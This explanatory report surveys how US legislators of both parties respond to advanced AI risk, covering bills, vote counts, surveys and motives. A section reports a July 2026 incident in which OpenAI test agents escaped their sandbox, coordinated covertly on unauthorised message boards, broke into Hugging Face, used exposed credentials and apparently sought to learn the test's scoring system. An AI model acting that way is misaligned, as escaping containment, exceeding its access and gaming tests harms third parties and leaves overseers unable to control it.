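# Why legislators of different parties act on advanced AI risk, and how their remedies differ

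## Advanced AI risk and how a legislature acts on it

Advanced AI risk is the risk of very large harm from the most capable AI systems through misuse, a large-scale accident, or their operators losing control of them. Legislators of opposing parties now say they take this risk seriously, but they propose very different remedies. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (AP, 2026) listed the leading ideas in the United States Congress in early December: federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of the strongest models, mandatory incident reporting, transparency rules, and a "kill switch" that would let a company stop its own system. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent who sits with the Democrats, wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. AP found no clear consensus on which of these ideas could reach a final bill.

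### The terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model is the trained program itself, which a company can build into a product such as a chatbot or coding tool. Because the most capable models change over time, a law about them has to define which ones it covers. Bills do this by the computing power used in training, the developer's revenue, or what the model can do. A computing threshold is easy to check but becomes outdated as training methods improve. A revenue threshold exempts small firms, even one with a dangerous model. A capability test comes closest to what legislators worry about, but somebody must examine a model before anyone knows whether the law applies to it.

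An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human supervision. A chatbot stops after answering a question, but an agent may work toward a goal for hours, searching the web, writing and running programs, checking the results and trying again. Its mistakes therefore include actions in the world as well as bad answers.

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' instructions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. A system that misbehaves but that staff can switch off and repair has a more ordinary fault. Loss of control does not require malice or consciousness, and it can occur while a system pursues the task its operators set by means that none of them authorised.

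Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. AP describes it as something AI companies are trying to build. The bills that would ban it each define it differently, and each bill's definition determines which research would have to stop.

Legislatures also deal with other AI issues, including children's use of chatbots, jobs, copyright, surveillance, and the electricity used by the data centres that run AI. In a legislative framework sent to Congress in March 2026, the White House asked it, according to AP's summary, to protect children, keep electricity costs from surging, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use the technology. These five aims address mostly familiar kinds of harm, and none concerns a catastrophe or a system beyond control. Advanced AI risk concerns events that are rare or have not yet happened, and that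 could be far larger.

Advanced AI risk overlaps with other policy areas. Controls on exports of AI chips, for example, are trade and defence policy, but they also affect who can train a frontier model. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, and they read the result as an apparent mandate to address AI policy. But the question doesn't separate voters with high electricity bills from voters who fear rogue AI, so it is weak evidence of concern about advanced AI risk in particular.

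### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

An incident in July 2026 gave legislators a concrete case to argue about. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability and ran the tests in an environment that should have kept the agents off the internet, but the agents got out. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that from 11 July, without any person directing them to, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, and widened their access over the next days.

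Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before anyone knew where it came from. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the entire attack and had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. It informed law enforcement but could not identify the model behind the agents.

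Five days later, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models, including an unreleased one, were responsible for the Hugging Face breach. A security alert on 19 July had led its staff to the agents' activity, which by then had turned back to OpenAI's own internal networks, and on 20 July they had linked it to the breach. OpenAI, which ran the agents, took nine days from the start of the breach to understand what they had done. In an update on 28 July, it added that the models had also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services, and that it had deactivated the unreleased model, a research prototype it had never planned to release.

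The scale of the incident became public on 26 August, when OpenAI published a 37-page technical post-mortem (Fortune, 2026) and two outside organisations published a 91-page report. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, and drew on six days at OpenAI's premises. According to a summary of its main figures by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, more than 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's scoring system worked, whereas OpenAI's first account, in July, had said they were looking for the test's solutions.

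Fortune reports that, at OpenAI's request, the outside researchers who wrote the independent report examined only 7 to 13 July. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and the researchers did not establish when OpenAI learned of it. The public therefore relies largely on OpenAI for information about the earlier weeks. OpenAI acknowledges that an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, and that the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp the significance of the agents' communication. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has since opened an inquiry.

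The incident only partly fits the definition of loss of control. The first half applies, because the agents went outside their task and attacked a third party. The second half applies only in part. OpenAI did not stop the agents for more than a week because it had not noticed what they were doing, but once it noticed, it began shutting the tests down and later locked the main model away. Because the agents ran with reduced safeguards, the incident also doesn't directly show how OpenAI's public products behave. Still, OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and expects other developers' models, including ones that anybody can download, to reach comparable capabilities soon.

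### The path of a bill in Congress

A federal statute normally needs the consent of the House of Representatives, the Senate and the president. A bill often begins as a discussion draft, a text that its sponsors circulate for comment. Once a member introduces it, it goes to the committee or committees with authority over its subject. Committee members can hold hearings, amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. Most bills die in committee, often without a vote. The majority party chairs the committees and, as Outlook India's *Can Trump Hold Congress?* explains, has more say over the calendar and which investigations get attention.

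AI has no committee of its own, and members disagree about whether it should. Hakeem Jeffries, the New York Democrat in line to become speaker of the House, declined in October to rule out a select panel on AI. Lau and colleagues cite a report by the news site Semafor that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against the idea to protect their own jurisdictions. Jurisdiction matters because a bill on frontier models can involve commerce, national security and the courts at once, and each additional committee with a claim on the bill can stall it.

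The House passes a bill by simple majority, which is 218 votes if all 435 members take part. Senate rules let a minority block most bills before the final vote by refusing to end debate, a practice called the filibuster. Mesa explains in *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle* that a motion to end debate, called cloture, takes three-fifths of the Senate, or 60 votes, so 41 senators can hold up a bill that a majority supports. They no longer have to keep talking to do so; an objection is enough. After cloture, the bill itself passes by simple majority.

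Both chambers must pass the same text. The president can then sign it into law or veto it. A vetoed bill becomes law only if two-thirds of each chamber vote to override the veto.

Budget reconciliation, a special procedure for bills on spending and taxes, lets a bill pass the Senate with 51 votes instead of 60, but strict rules limit what the bill can include. A tax on AI companies might qualify, but a duty to submit models to outside testing, or a power to halt a model, would be hard to present as a budget measure. Legislators can also attach a proposal to a bill that Congress has to pass anyway, such as the annual defence authorisation. Members of both parties tried this in November 2026 with limits on chip exports to China. Attaching a proposal makes it harder for a single member to object, since blocking the proposal also means blocking the defence bill, but the bill still needs 60 votes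 in the Senate and the president's signature.

### The elections of November 2026 and the vote arithmetic

Republicans held both chambers of Congress before the 2026 midterm elections. They led the House 218 to 214, with two vacancies and an independent who sided with them, and the Senate 53 to 47 (Cyprus Mail, *What you need to know about the 2026 US midterm elections*, 2026). Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. By 1 December, Lau and colleagues had counted at least 259 Democrats to 173 Republicans in the House, and 56 Democrats to 44 Republicans in the Senate, counting independents who caucus with the Democrats as Democrats.

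Lee (2026) reports in *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years* that a recount in Minnesota has since brought the Democrats to 260 House seats. Two Louisiana seats will be decided in runoffs on 12 December, and Republicans are the favourites in both, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*. The old Republican majorities remain in charge until the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Bills that have not become law by then lapse, and their sponsors have to introduce them again.

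The table compares the votes each step requires with the number of seats Democrats hold, assuming every member votes and all Democrats vote together.

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, passage | 218 | 260 | 0 |
| Senate, ending debate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Senate, passage | 51 | 56 | 0 |
| House, overriding a veto | 290 | 260 | 30 |
| Senate, overriding a veto | 67 | 56 | 11 |

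House Democrats can lose 42 of their own members and still pass a bill without Republican votes. In the Senate, Democrats need four Republicans to reach a final vote. Overriding a veto would take 11 of the 44 Republican senators and about one in six House Republicans. The House figure was 31 when the count stood at 259 Democratic seats, and it would fall to 28 if Democrats won both Louisiana runoffs. Absences reduce the number of votes needed for an override, which takes two-thirds of the members voting, but not the 60 votes needed for cloture.

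Democrats could remove the 60-vote hurdle themselves. Under the "nuclear option", 51 senators can set a new precedent that lets bills advance by simple majority. *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (Greene, 2026) reports that the party is divided over doing so. Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as their leader on 1 December, has not committed either way. Even without the hurdle, a Republican president could veto an AI bill that passed with only Democratic votes. *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026), a commentary in Independent Voter News, argues that President Trump's veto could keep even the most sweeping reform from having any effect until 2029.

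In an interview quoted in NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026), Trump promised in general terms to become "Mr. Veto" and added that "at some point we'll probably make deals." On AI, he has so far favoured letting the companies police themselves.

Under the present rules, a federal statute on advanced AI in the next Congress needs at least four Republican senators and the president's signature. Without the signature, it needs 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives willing to vote against their own president. Even four Republican senators may be hard to find. The New Republic's *Why I’m Nervous as Hell*, an opinion piece from the left, argues that three might well vote to end debate on a given bill, but that the fourth, whose vote would be decisive, would invite a well-financed challenger in the next party primary. It adds that Democrats may need a fifth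 Republican because they cannot count on one of their own senators, John Fetterman. Its examples are health subsidies and the minimum wage, which the parties have fought over for years. The argument applies to AI only to the extent that Republican voters come to see limits on AI as a Democratic cause too.

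## How far concern about advanced AI crosses party lines

Worry about advanced AI is common among voters and local officials in both American parties, but a much smaller share of Congress has sponsored or cosponsored a bill about it. The parties disagree more about what government should do than about whether there is a danger. Bills, letters and votes are evidence of what politicians do in public, but few politicians have had to act yet. Surveys cover far more people, but respondents risk nothing by their answers.

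### Sponsors of federal bills

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would have the Energy Department test advanced systems, has gained cosponsors slowly. Senator Hawley introduced it in September 2025 with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, according to U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, joined them in March 2026. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) noted that she chairs a subcommittee of the Senate Commerce Committee, which has the bill, and suggested that her influence might get it a hearing there. By June the committee had taken no recorded action, and Blackburn was the only one of its 28 members to have cosponsored the bill, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.

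The table below counts sponsors of the main federal proposals. It includes cosponsors for the Risk Evaluation Act but only lead sponsors for the others. The Lobby News' *S. 2938 · 119th Congress · Senate* lists one cosponsor of the Act from each party. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) identifies the sponsors of the two House bills. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes a Senate bill by John Thune and Amy Klobuchar that was still unpublished in mid-September. Senator Sanders's office announced the proposed ban on superintelligence.

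| Proposal | Main remedy | Democrats and allied independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Senate) | Federal testing | 1 (Blumenthal) | 2 (Hawley, Blackburn) |
| Frontier Act (House) | Public safety frameworks | 1 (Trahan) | 1 (Obernolte) |
| Kill-switch bill (House) | Required means of shutdown | 1 (Lieu) | 1 (Moran) |
| Thune–Klobuchar bill (Senate, in preparation) | Unpublished in September 2026 | 1 (Klobuchar) | 2 (Thune, Cruz) |
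| Superintelligence ban | Pause and prohibition | 2 (Sanders, Casar) | 0 |

Four of the five proposals have a leading name from each party, but this is weaker evidence of cross-party concern than it looks. Sponsors select themselves, and one partner from the other side is enough to make a bill bipartisan. Such pairs are common in AI legislation, including on subjects that have little to do with catastrophe. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists a Democrat and a Republican behind a bill on federal officials' use of AI-generated content, and another such pair behind a bill on AI scams.

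The table lists four Republican senators, as many as Democrats will need in January to end debate. But they are split between two bills, and neither has come to a vote. Sponsorship can also understate support, because members may vote for a bill they did not sponsor. In mid-September, Roll Call judged that no AI safety bill had a critical mass of support and that neither party had united behind a plan. By early December, AP reported, more bills and drafts were circulating, and some Republicans had joined Democrats in proposals to slow AI development.

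### Letters to Congress

On 15 September 2026, seven Democrats and three Republicans in the House signed a letter asking their leaders to "immediately take up legislation" on AI oversight, security and transparency, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. The Republicans were Jay Obernolte of California, Scott Franklin of Florida and Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania. The ten members cited incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and argued that Congress could not rely on the companies' testing or voluntary incident reports. They mentioned dozens of existing bills but did not demand action on any particular one, and signing a letter commits a politician to less than sponsoring a bill. Even so, only three of roughly 220 House Republicans signed.

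The journalist Courtney Rozen described a similar imbalance that month, with Democrats leading the calls for new rules and fewer Republicans joining in. Her examples included Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee and spoke on television about AI's "catastrophic risks".

State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of their states, were more specific. *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026) announced a letter from 26 of them on 24 September. They argued that what the agents did in the Hugging Face incident would probably have been a crime if a person had done it. They blamed reinforcement learning, a training method that can teach a model to use reckless means by rewarding it for reaching its goals.

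The attorneys general asked Congress for:

- federal oversight of safety testing, led by experts in model safety
- a government-led response to incidents, with public findings
- safety decisions by experienced leaders whom the pursuit of profit does not constrain
- international cooperation to pace AI development and prevent harmful superintelligence
- no preemption of state laws, and authority for state officials to enforce the federal ones.

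Raoul's office describes the coalition of 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa as bipartisan, but nearly all the states in it have Democratic attorneys general. Oklahoma's attorney general, Gentner Drummond, is a Republican. Texas, Florida and Ohio did not sign. According to the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG, 2025), 36 attorneys general signed a letter in November 2025 opposing a proposed federal ban on state AI laws, citing scams, deepfakes and harmful interactions with children and the elderly. Ten more attorneys general therefore defended their states' powers over familiar harms than asked Congress to regulate the industry and head off harmful superintelligence. The letters also differed in other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to doubts about advanced AI risk alone.

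### Votes in state legislatures

A roll-call vote is better evidence of concern across party lines than a signature because it makes every member present choose. Congress has held almost no roll-call votes on advanced AI risk. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote in July 2025 was on the broader question of whether states may regulate AI at all. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, but Democrats hold large majorities in all three legislatures and needed no Republican votes, so passage alone doesn't show whether the parties agreed.

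Earlier state laws on narrower uses of AI are more informative because researchers have traced how the parties' votes on them changed. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) follows four cases through hearings, amendments and final votes between 2019 and 2022.

In Idaho, a Republican sponsor wanted to require proof that software used to assess defendants before trial was free of bias. Opponents disputed that such bias existed. The sponsor dropped that requirement but kept one to make the software's documentation public, and a legislature with a large Republican majority passed the bill unanimously. In 2019, Illinois legislators of both parties agreed that employers must tell applicants and get their consent before using AI to review interview videos. Two years later, a small bloc of Republicans voted against an amendment that required some employers to report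 applicants' race and ethnicity, although it had no enforcement provisions.

Colorado legislators split entirely along party lines in 2021 over a bill on discrimination in insurance pricing. The following year, some Republicans, including vocal opponents of the insurance bill, supported a stricter bill on facial recognition. Jacobson and her colleagues suggest that the choice of witnesses may help explain the change. Insurers and civil rights groups fought over the first bill, and no academics testified. Six academics testified on the second, all in favour.

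Jacobson and colleagues conclude that parties agree most easily on AI when the problem seems new and the remedy is soft, such as disclosure. Agreement weakens once a bill touches an old partisan quarrel or gives the state a larger role. Advanced AI risk is a fairly new problem on which neither party has decades of fixed positions, but compulsory testing, shutdown orders and bans are among the strictest forms of AI regulation. Jacobson and colleagues warn that early cooperation may be a "pseudo-consensus" that breaks down as proposals become more demanding, and they see signs of this since 2022. However, they studied only enacted laws, so their cases leave out bills that failed because of disagreement.

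### Surveys of officials and voters

In December 2021 the same researchers also emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states answered. In one question, respondents had to choose between two views: that AI's benefits are tremendous and its risks "will not be too difficult to address", or that its social and ethical risks are a major concern that innovators must take more seriously.

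*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected county, municipal and township officials, with 524 respondents in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, after ChatGPT's release. Respondents rated their agreement with the statement "AI should be regulated by the government" on a five-point scale.

The most useful recent source on voters' views is a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The poll surveyed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

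| View | Respondents | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | State legislators, 2021–22 | 76% | 70% | 6 |
| Prefer formal government regulation to softer oversight | State legislators, 2021–22 | 67% | 38% | 29 |
| Government should regulate AI | Local officials, 2022 | 75% | 43% | 32 |
| Government should regulate AI | Local officials, 2023 | 84% | 68% | 16 |
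| AI is developing too fast | Adults, September 2026 | 76% | 54% | 22 |

The state legislators largely agreed across party lines about the danger but disagreed sharply about how to respond. Hatz and her co-authors found the same thing with a larger sample. They asked about 17 possible effects of AI, from surveillance to great-power war, and found statistically significant party differences on only two, physical health and quality of life. Republicans were more pessimistic about both.

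Party mattered far more for views on policy. On a scale from −2 to +2, support for regulation fell by 0.363 points with each step from Democrat to independent to Republican, after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other traits. A Republican therefore scored about 0.73 points below a comparable Democrat. On rules to make deployed AI systems "safe, robust, and fair", the difference was about 0.61 points, though 72% of all respondents favoured such rules.

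The two survey waves do not establish that the parties are converging. Republican support for regulation rose by 25 points between them and Democratic support by nine, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant, and each wave used a different sample. Hatz and colleagues also caution against applying their results to state or federal politicians.

The state survey is weaker still. Only about 2% of those invited took part, and roughly 43 of the respondents were Democrats, so it could easily have missed a moderate gap between the parties. Both surveys also predate the events that now drive the debate. Local officials were asked about jobs, misinformation and surveillance, but not about loss of control, and the phrase "social and ethical risks" is too broad to show which risks respondents had in mind. The results are good evidence that officials from both parties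 could share concerns about AI, but we can infer little from them about what the same officials think of rogue AI agents in 2026.

In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with similar shares in each party. President Trump had called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax" on 14 September, ten days before the interviews began, yet 54% of Republicans said that AI was developing too fast. Party supporters often adopt their leaders' opinions, and this figure suggests that many Republican voters had not yet done so on AI. However, ten days is a short time for such an effect to appear.

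Respondents rated each aim separately and could call several very important, so their support for human control doesn't show what they would give up for it. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that Republicans put more weight than Democrats on economic growth and competition with China, the two aims that opponents of strict rules invoke most often. People also fear different things. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the interviewer that job loss was his first concern and then brought up the film *Terminator*.

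Neither party has won the public's trust on AI. Labow reports that 23% trust the Democrats more on the issue, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither. This leaves room for politicians of either party to take up the issue, but it also means voters have no strong habit of rewarding one party for acting on it. The NBC exit poll in November measured how important the issue was to people's votes, but it combined AI with data centres in one question.

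### What members of Congress say

Two attempts to cover every member of Congress reached conclusions that at first seem to conflict. One is *What Washington Says About AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. The post used one AI model to find each member's public statements and a second to score how seriously the member took AGI, how much they worried about human extinction or a comparable disaster, and how much they focused on competition with China. It then compared these scores with a standard rating of members' ideology.

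*What Washington Says About AGI* found that roughly 20 members of Congress, fewer than one in 25, took AGI seriously, and that left-right ideology did not separate them from the rest. Their concerns differed, however. Blumenthal and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, worried about safety, while the post found that the Republican representatives Rick Crawford and Brett Guthrie feared only losing a race to China. The post describes the exercise as subjective and noisy, and a model that scores press statements may mistake a member's silence for lack of concern. It used models from 2025 or earlier, so its count probably predates the Hugging Face incident and would be higher today.

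The other attempt, NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, found that views now largely follow party lines. Most Democrats want more guardrails and most Republicans prefer a hands-off approach. The two findings are compatible because the LessWrong author scored beliefs about the technology, while the NOTUS reporter described what members want done about it. The surveys of officials show the same divide between beliefs and policy preferences.

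*Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of speeches about AI and work in 33 parliaments, found that speakers' remedies tended to follow from how they saw AI. Those who described it as a threat leaned toward regulation, and those who saw an opportunity overwhelmingly favoured investment. The radical left stood out for seeing AI as a threat and wanting to restrict it, while the mainstream right, the radical right and, on balance, social democrats wanted to help it spread. Because these speeches concerned jobs, a familiar argument about markets and the state may have tied diagnosis to remedy more closely than it would in debates about losing control of AI.

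A member of Congress who expresses general worry about AI may not agree with other worried members about what the danger is. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, from Representative Min's office, describes a private gathering of members of both parties. A Virginia Democrat was alarmed that federal workers might feed sensitive data to chatbots. A Virginia Republican feared that an AI system might keep American forces from using lethal force because it judged the action immoral. An Arizona Democrat raised the technology's energy use and effects on the climate. These concerns are different enough that the three would have trouble writing a bill together.

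### Party leaders

The leaders who control the agenda have been less supportive of AI legislation than the members who sponsor bills. In September, the House speaker, Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, called the industry's warnings about human extinction overstated and said of the companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." He added that the United States would lose its lead over China if it adopted a moratorium. According to Roll Call, the second-ranking Senate Republican, John Barrasso, saw no proposal ready for a vote. Several senators said that their party's policy lunch on 15 September, when alarm was at its highest, had not discussed AI regulation in depth.

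Republican leaders disagreed. Thune, then the Senate majority leader, thought his bill with Klobuchar was the "right approach" but doubted it would gain support. Thom Tillis, a retiring senator from North Carolina, rejected the president's talk of a hoax but wanted the industry to develop its own rules before Congress made some of them law.

Democratic leaders are more willing to legislate, but they also disagree among themselves. Hakeem Jeffries cited Lori Trahan's work on the Frontier Act as an example of what his party was doing on AI, although some Democrats disliked the bill because it limited state law. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposes light regulation and will not accept preemption of state law in exchange for a weak federal standard.

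Few possible Democratic presidential candidates have publicly backed Sanders's position. In August, Axios asked nearly 20 of them whether they supported his call for AI executives to "stop building machines that humans cannot control", and only one gave a direct answer (*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, 2026).

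## Why legislators with different politics take up the issue

Legislators who call advanced AI dangerous often have different reasons for thinking so. Josh Hawley, a conservative Republican, and Bernie Sanders, a democratic socialist, both want Congress to restrain the companies that build frontier models. Hawley talks mostly about human worth and the power of a small elite, while Sanders now talks about the survival of humanity. Their speeches and letters show the reasons they give in public. Events, company insiders, voters, advocates and donors may also have influenced them, but the evidence for that is more indirect.

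### The reasons members give

National security is the most conventional reason, and members of either party can cite it without breaking with their own side. On 14 September 2026 Schumer demanded a classified briefing for all senators on tests of frontier models, China's access to advanced chips and AI-enabled cyberattacks on American infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. Klobuchar's planned bill addresses nuclear and biological threats that AI could worsen. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report, quotes Ted Cruz, who hopes to advance that bill, as saying on television, "This is scary stuff." Opponents of regulation also cite national security, as Johnson does when he warns of losing the race to China.

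Hawley's distrust of technology companies predates the Hugging Face incident. In September 2025 he told the National Conservatism Conference in Washington that AI would push aside truckers, cashiers and entry-level professionals while "tech barons" gained more wealth and influence than anyone before them. He predicted "a new kind of caste system", UnHerd (2025) reported. In June 2026 he told the Teamsters union that "mega corporations" had "lost their moral compass", according to Axios' *Republican Sen. Josh Hawley rips AI "cheerleaders," backs Teamsters union agenda* (2026). Sanders bases his distrust on the companies' own admissions. He argues that their leaders openly concede gaps in their understanding of AI and are losing control of it, so society would be irresponsible to let them continue, according to AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026).

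Senator Josh Hawley also makes a moral and religious argument. He opened his 2025 speech at the NatCon5 conference with the epic of Gilgamesh, the ancient king who searched for immortality. He was criticizing transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, and objected that this ideal "rejects the common man’s worth" (*Senator Hawley Warns ‘AI Threatens the Working Man’ at NatCon5*, Hawley's office, 2025). At a gala in 2026, he described a national covenant that his generation would keep or break over AI, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank. He asked Republicans to choose between being "the party of the boardroom" and standing for "the sanctity of the individual". Hawley was far from the only speaker at the 2025 conference to denounce transhumanism, according to *The right’s looming war over AI*, an opinion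 piece in the Christian magazine WORLD.

The argument from dignity applies even if AI stays under human control. On this view, a perfectly obedient system that made most people's work and judgement worthless would be just as objectionable as one that escaped control. A legislator who starts from human dignity may therefore support limits on AI while doubting that it could cause human extinction.

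Hawley and Sanders are closest on workers. Hawley supports a bill to stop employers from dragging out contract talks with unions, and he presents AI as another way for powerful companies to harm ordinary employees. On the left, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a federal moratorium on new AI data centres. *Meeting the Coming Wave* discusses their bill as part of the emerging politics of AI and work.

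Sanders and Hawley speak differently about extinction. After an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 with a warning about human extinction, Sanders treated the warning as a reason to ban superintelligence. His partner in the House, Greg Casar, wrote "This is an emergency" (Common Dreams, *'This Is an Emergency'*). Hawley was more guarded. He told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he would investigate "growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). He then asked what would happen if AI agents hacked banks, utilities or other critical infrastructure, and who would be liable.

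Hawley also tailors his argument to his audience. He spoke about human worth to conservatives, about fair wages to a union and about rogue AI to OpenAI. He may believe all of these arguments, but his speeches are better evidence of what he thinks will persuade each audience than of why he first took up the issue.

### An issue the parties have not yet divided over

Issue evolution is the process by which a question that once cut across party lines comes to divide the parties. Edward Carmines and James Stimson developed the idea to explain American racial politics. Both parties had been split internally over civil rights, but from the 1960s their leaders took clearer and more opposed positions. Activists noticed, and voters gradually sorted themselves to match. Before this sorting happens, politicians can take up an issue without seeming to join the other side.

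Jacobson and colleagues offer a related explanation for early cooperation on AI in the states. Because AI had no settled coalitions or policy field of its own, supporters could attach a bill to whichever existing field offered the least resistance, which the researchers call "subsystem shopping". In their survey of state legislators in 2021 and 2022, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties.

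Members of Congress can also act on AI without taking a side in the older disputes over racial bias or insurance that split state legislators. Hawley is investigating OpenAI through a subcommittee on disaster management. A bill announced by Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, treats AI agents largely as a matter of technical standards.

Issue evolution helps explain why the parties could cooperate, but not why members cared about advanced AI or why so many spoke up in September 2026. By then, partisan sorting may already have begun. On the day Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax, Schumer accused his administration of "looking the other way". Voters could learn each party's position from statements like these. But neither party was united. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress on AI,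 which Johnson opposed. Many Democrats wanted narrower measures than Sanders did.

Disagreement among AI executives may slow the split between the parties on AI. Jacobson and colleagues asked state legislators whose advice on AI mattered most, and Republicans ranked private companies a standard deviation higher than Democrats did. Republicans who listen to industry now hear some AI executives ask for restraint and others warn against it.

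### Incidents and warnings from insiders

A focusing event is a sudden, conspicuous event that can draw political attention to a problem. Schiff found in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* that those who shaped the early federal agenda on AI paid minimal attention to events that raised social and ethical concerns, and more to economic and geopolitical ones. The Hugging Face incident was more likely to draw attention because it was also a cyberattack, and Congress already understood cyberattacks as a security problem.

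When Hawley and Blumenthal asked for a vote on their bill in September, they wrote that recent attacks by AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the agents' ability to damage American cyber infrastructure. Solender notes that crises are now the most common occasion for cross-party cooperation in Congress, citing the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun safety laws that followed the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. Those laws are only loosely related to the two crises, though, so they are weak evidence that an incident leads to a law about its cause.

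The widest reaction followed a warning from Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. On 8 September 2026 he announced his resignation and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10%. Another Anthropic employee, Samuel Marks, said that people with such fears keep building AI because of commercial incentives and because they believe less responsible developers would otherwise build it first.

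Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Most were Democrats, with a handful of Republicans. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser interviewed by the Wall Street Journal, thought most politicians were hearing from an AI researcher for the first time. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*.

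Insiders are persuasive partly because they seem to speak against their own interests. Coxon, for example, gave up his equity in Anthropic. But this can also arouse suspicion. Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could ruin them. Cruz and the White House AI adviser, David Sacks, shared posts questioning whether Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits that warn about AI and donate to liberal causes. The Wall Street Journal found that these groups had some ties to Anthropic personnel, and Coxon said the decision to leave was his own.

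Some Democrats also doubted Coxon. A senior Democrat on a House committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually lose credibility. The same Democrat still supported a select committee on AI because it would spare other members' staff from having to learn the subject.

### What gets a legislator's attention

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested whether stories interest legislators in AI as much as expert information does. In late 2021, they worked with a nonpartisan AI think tank to email more than 7,300 U.S. state legislative offices. They randomly assigned each office one of six messages, each combining one of three types of content with one of two themes, technological competition or ethics.

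| Type of message | Content | Engagement compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative | A story, for example about rivalry with China or about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition | 34% higher |
| Expert information | Neutral facts about AI, with a fact sheet | 28% higher |
| Control | Background on the think tank and a link to its website | Baseline |

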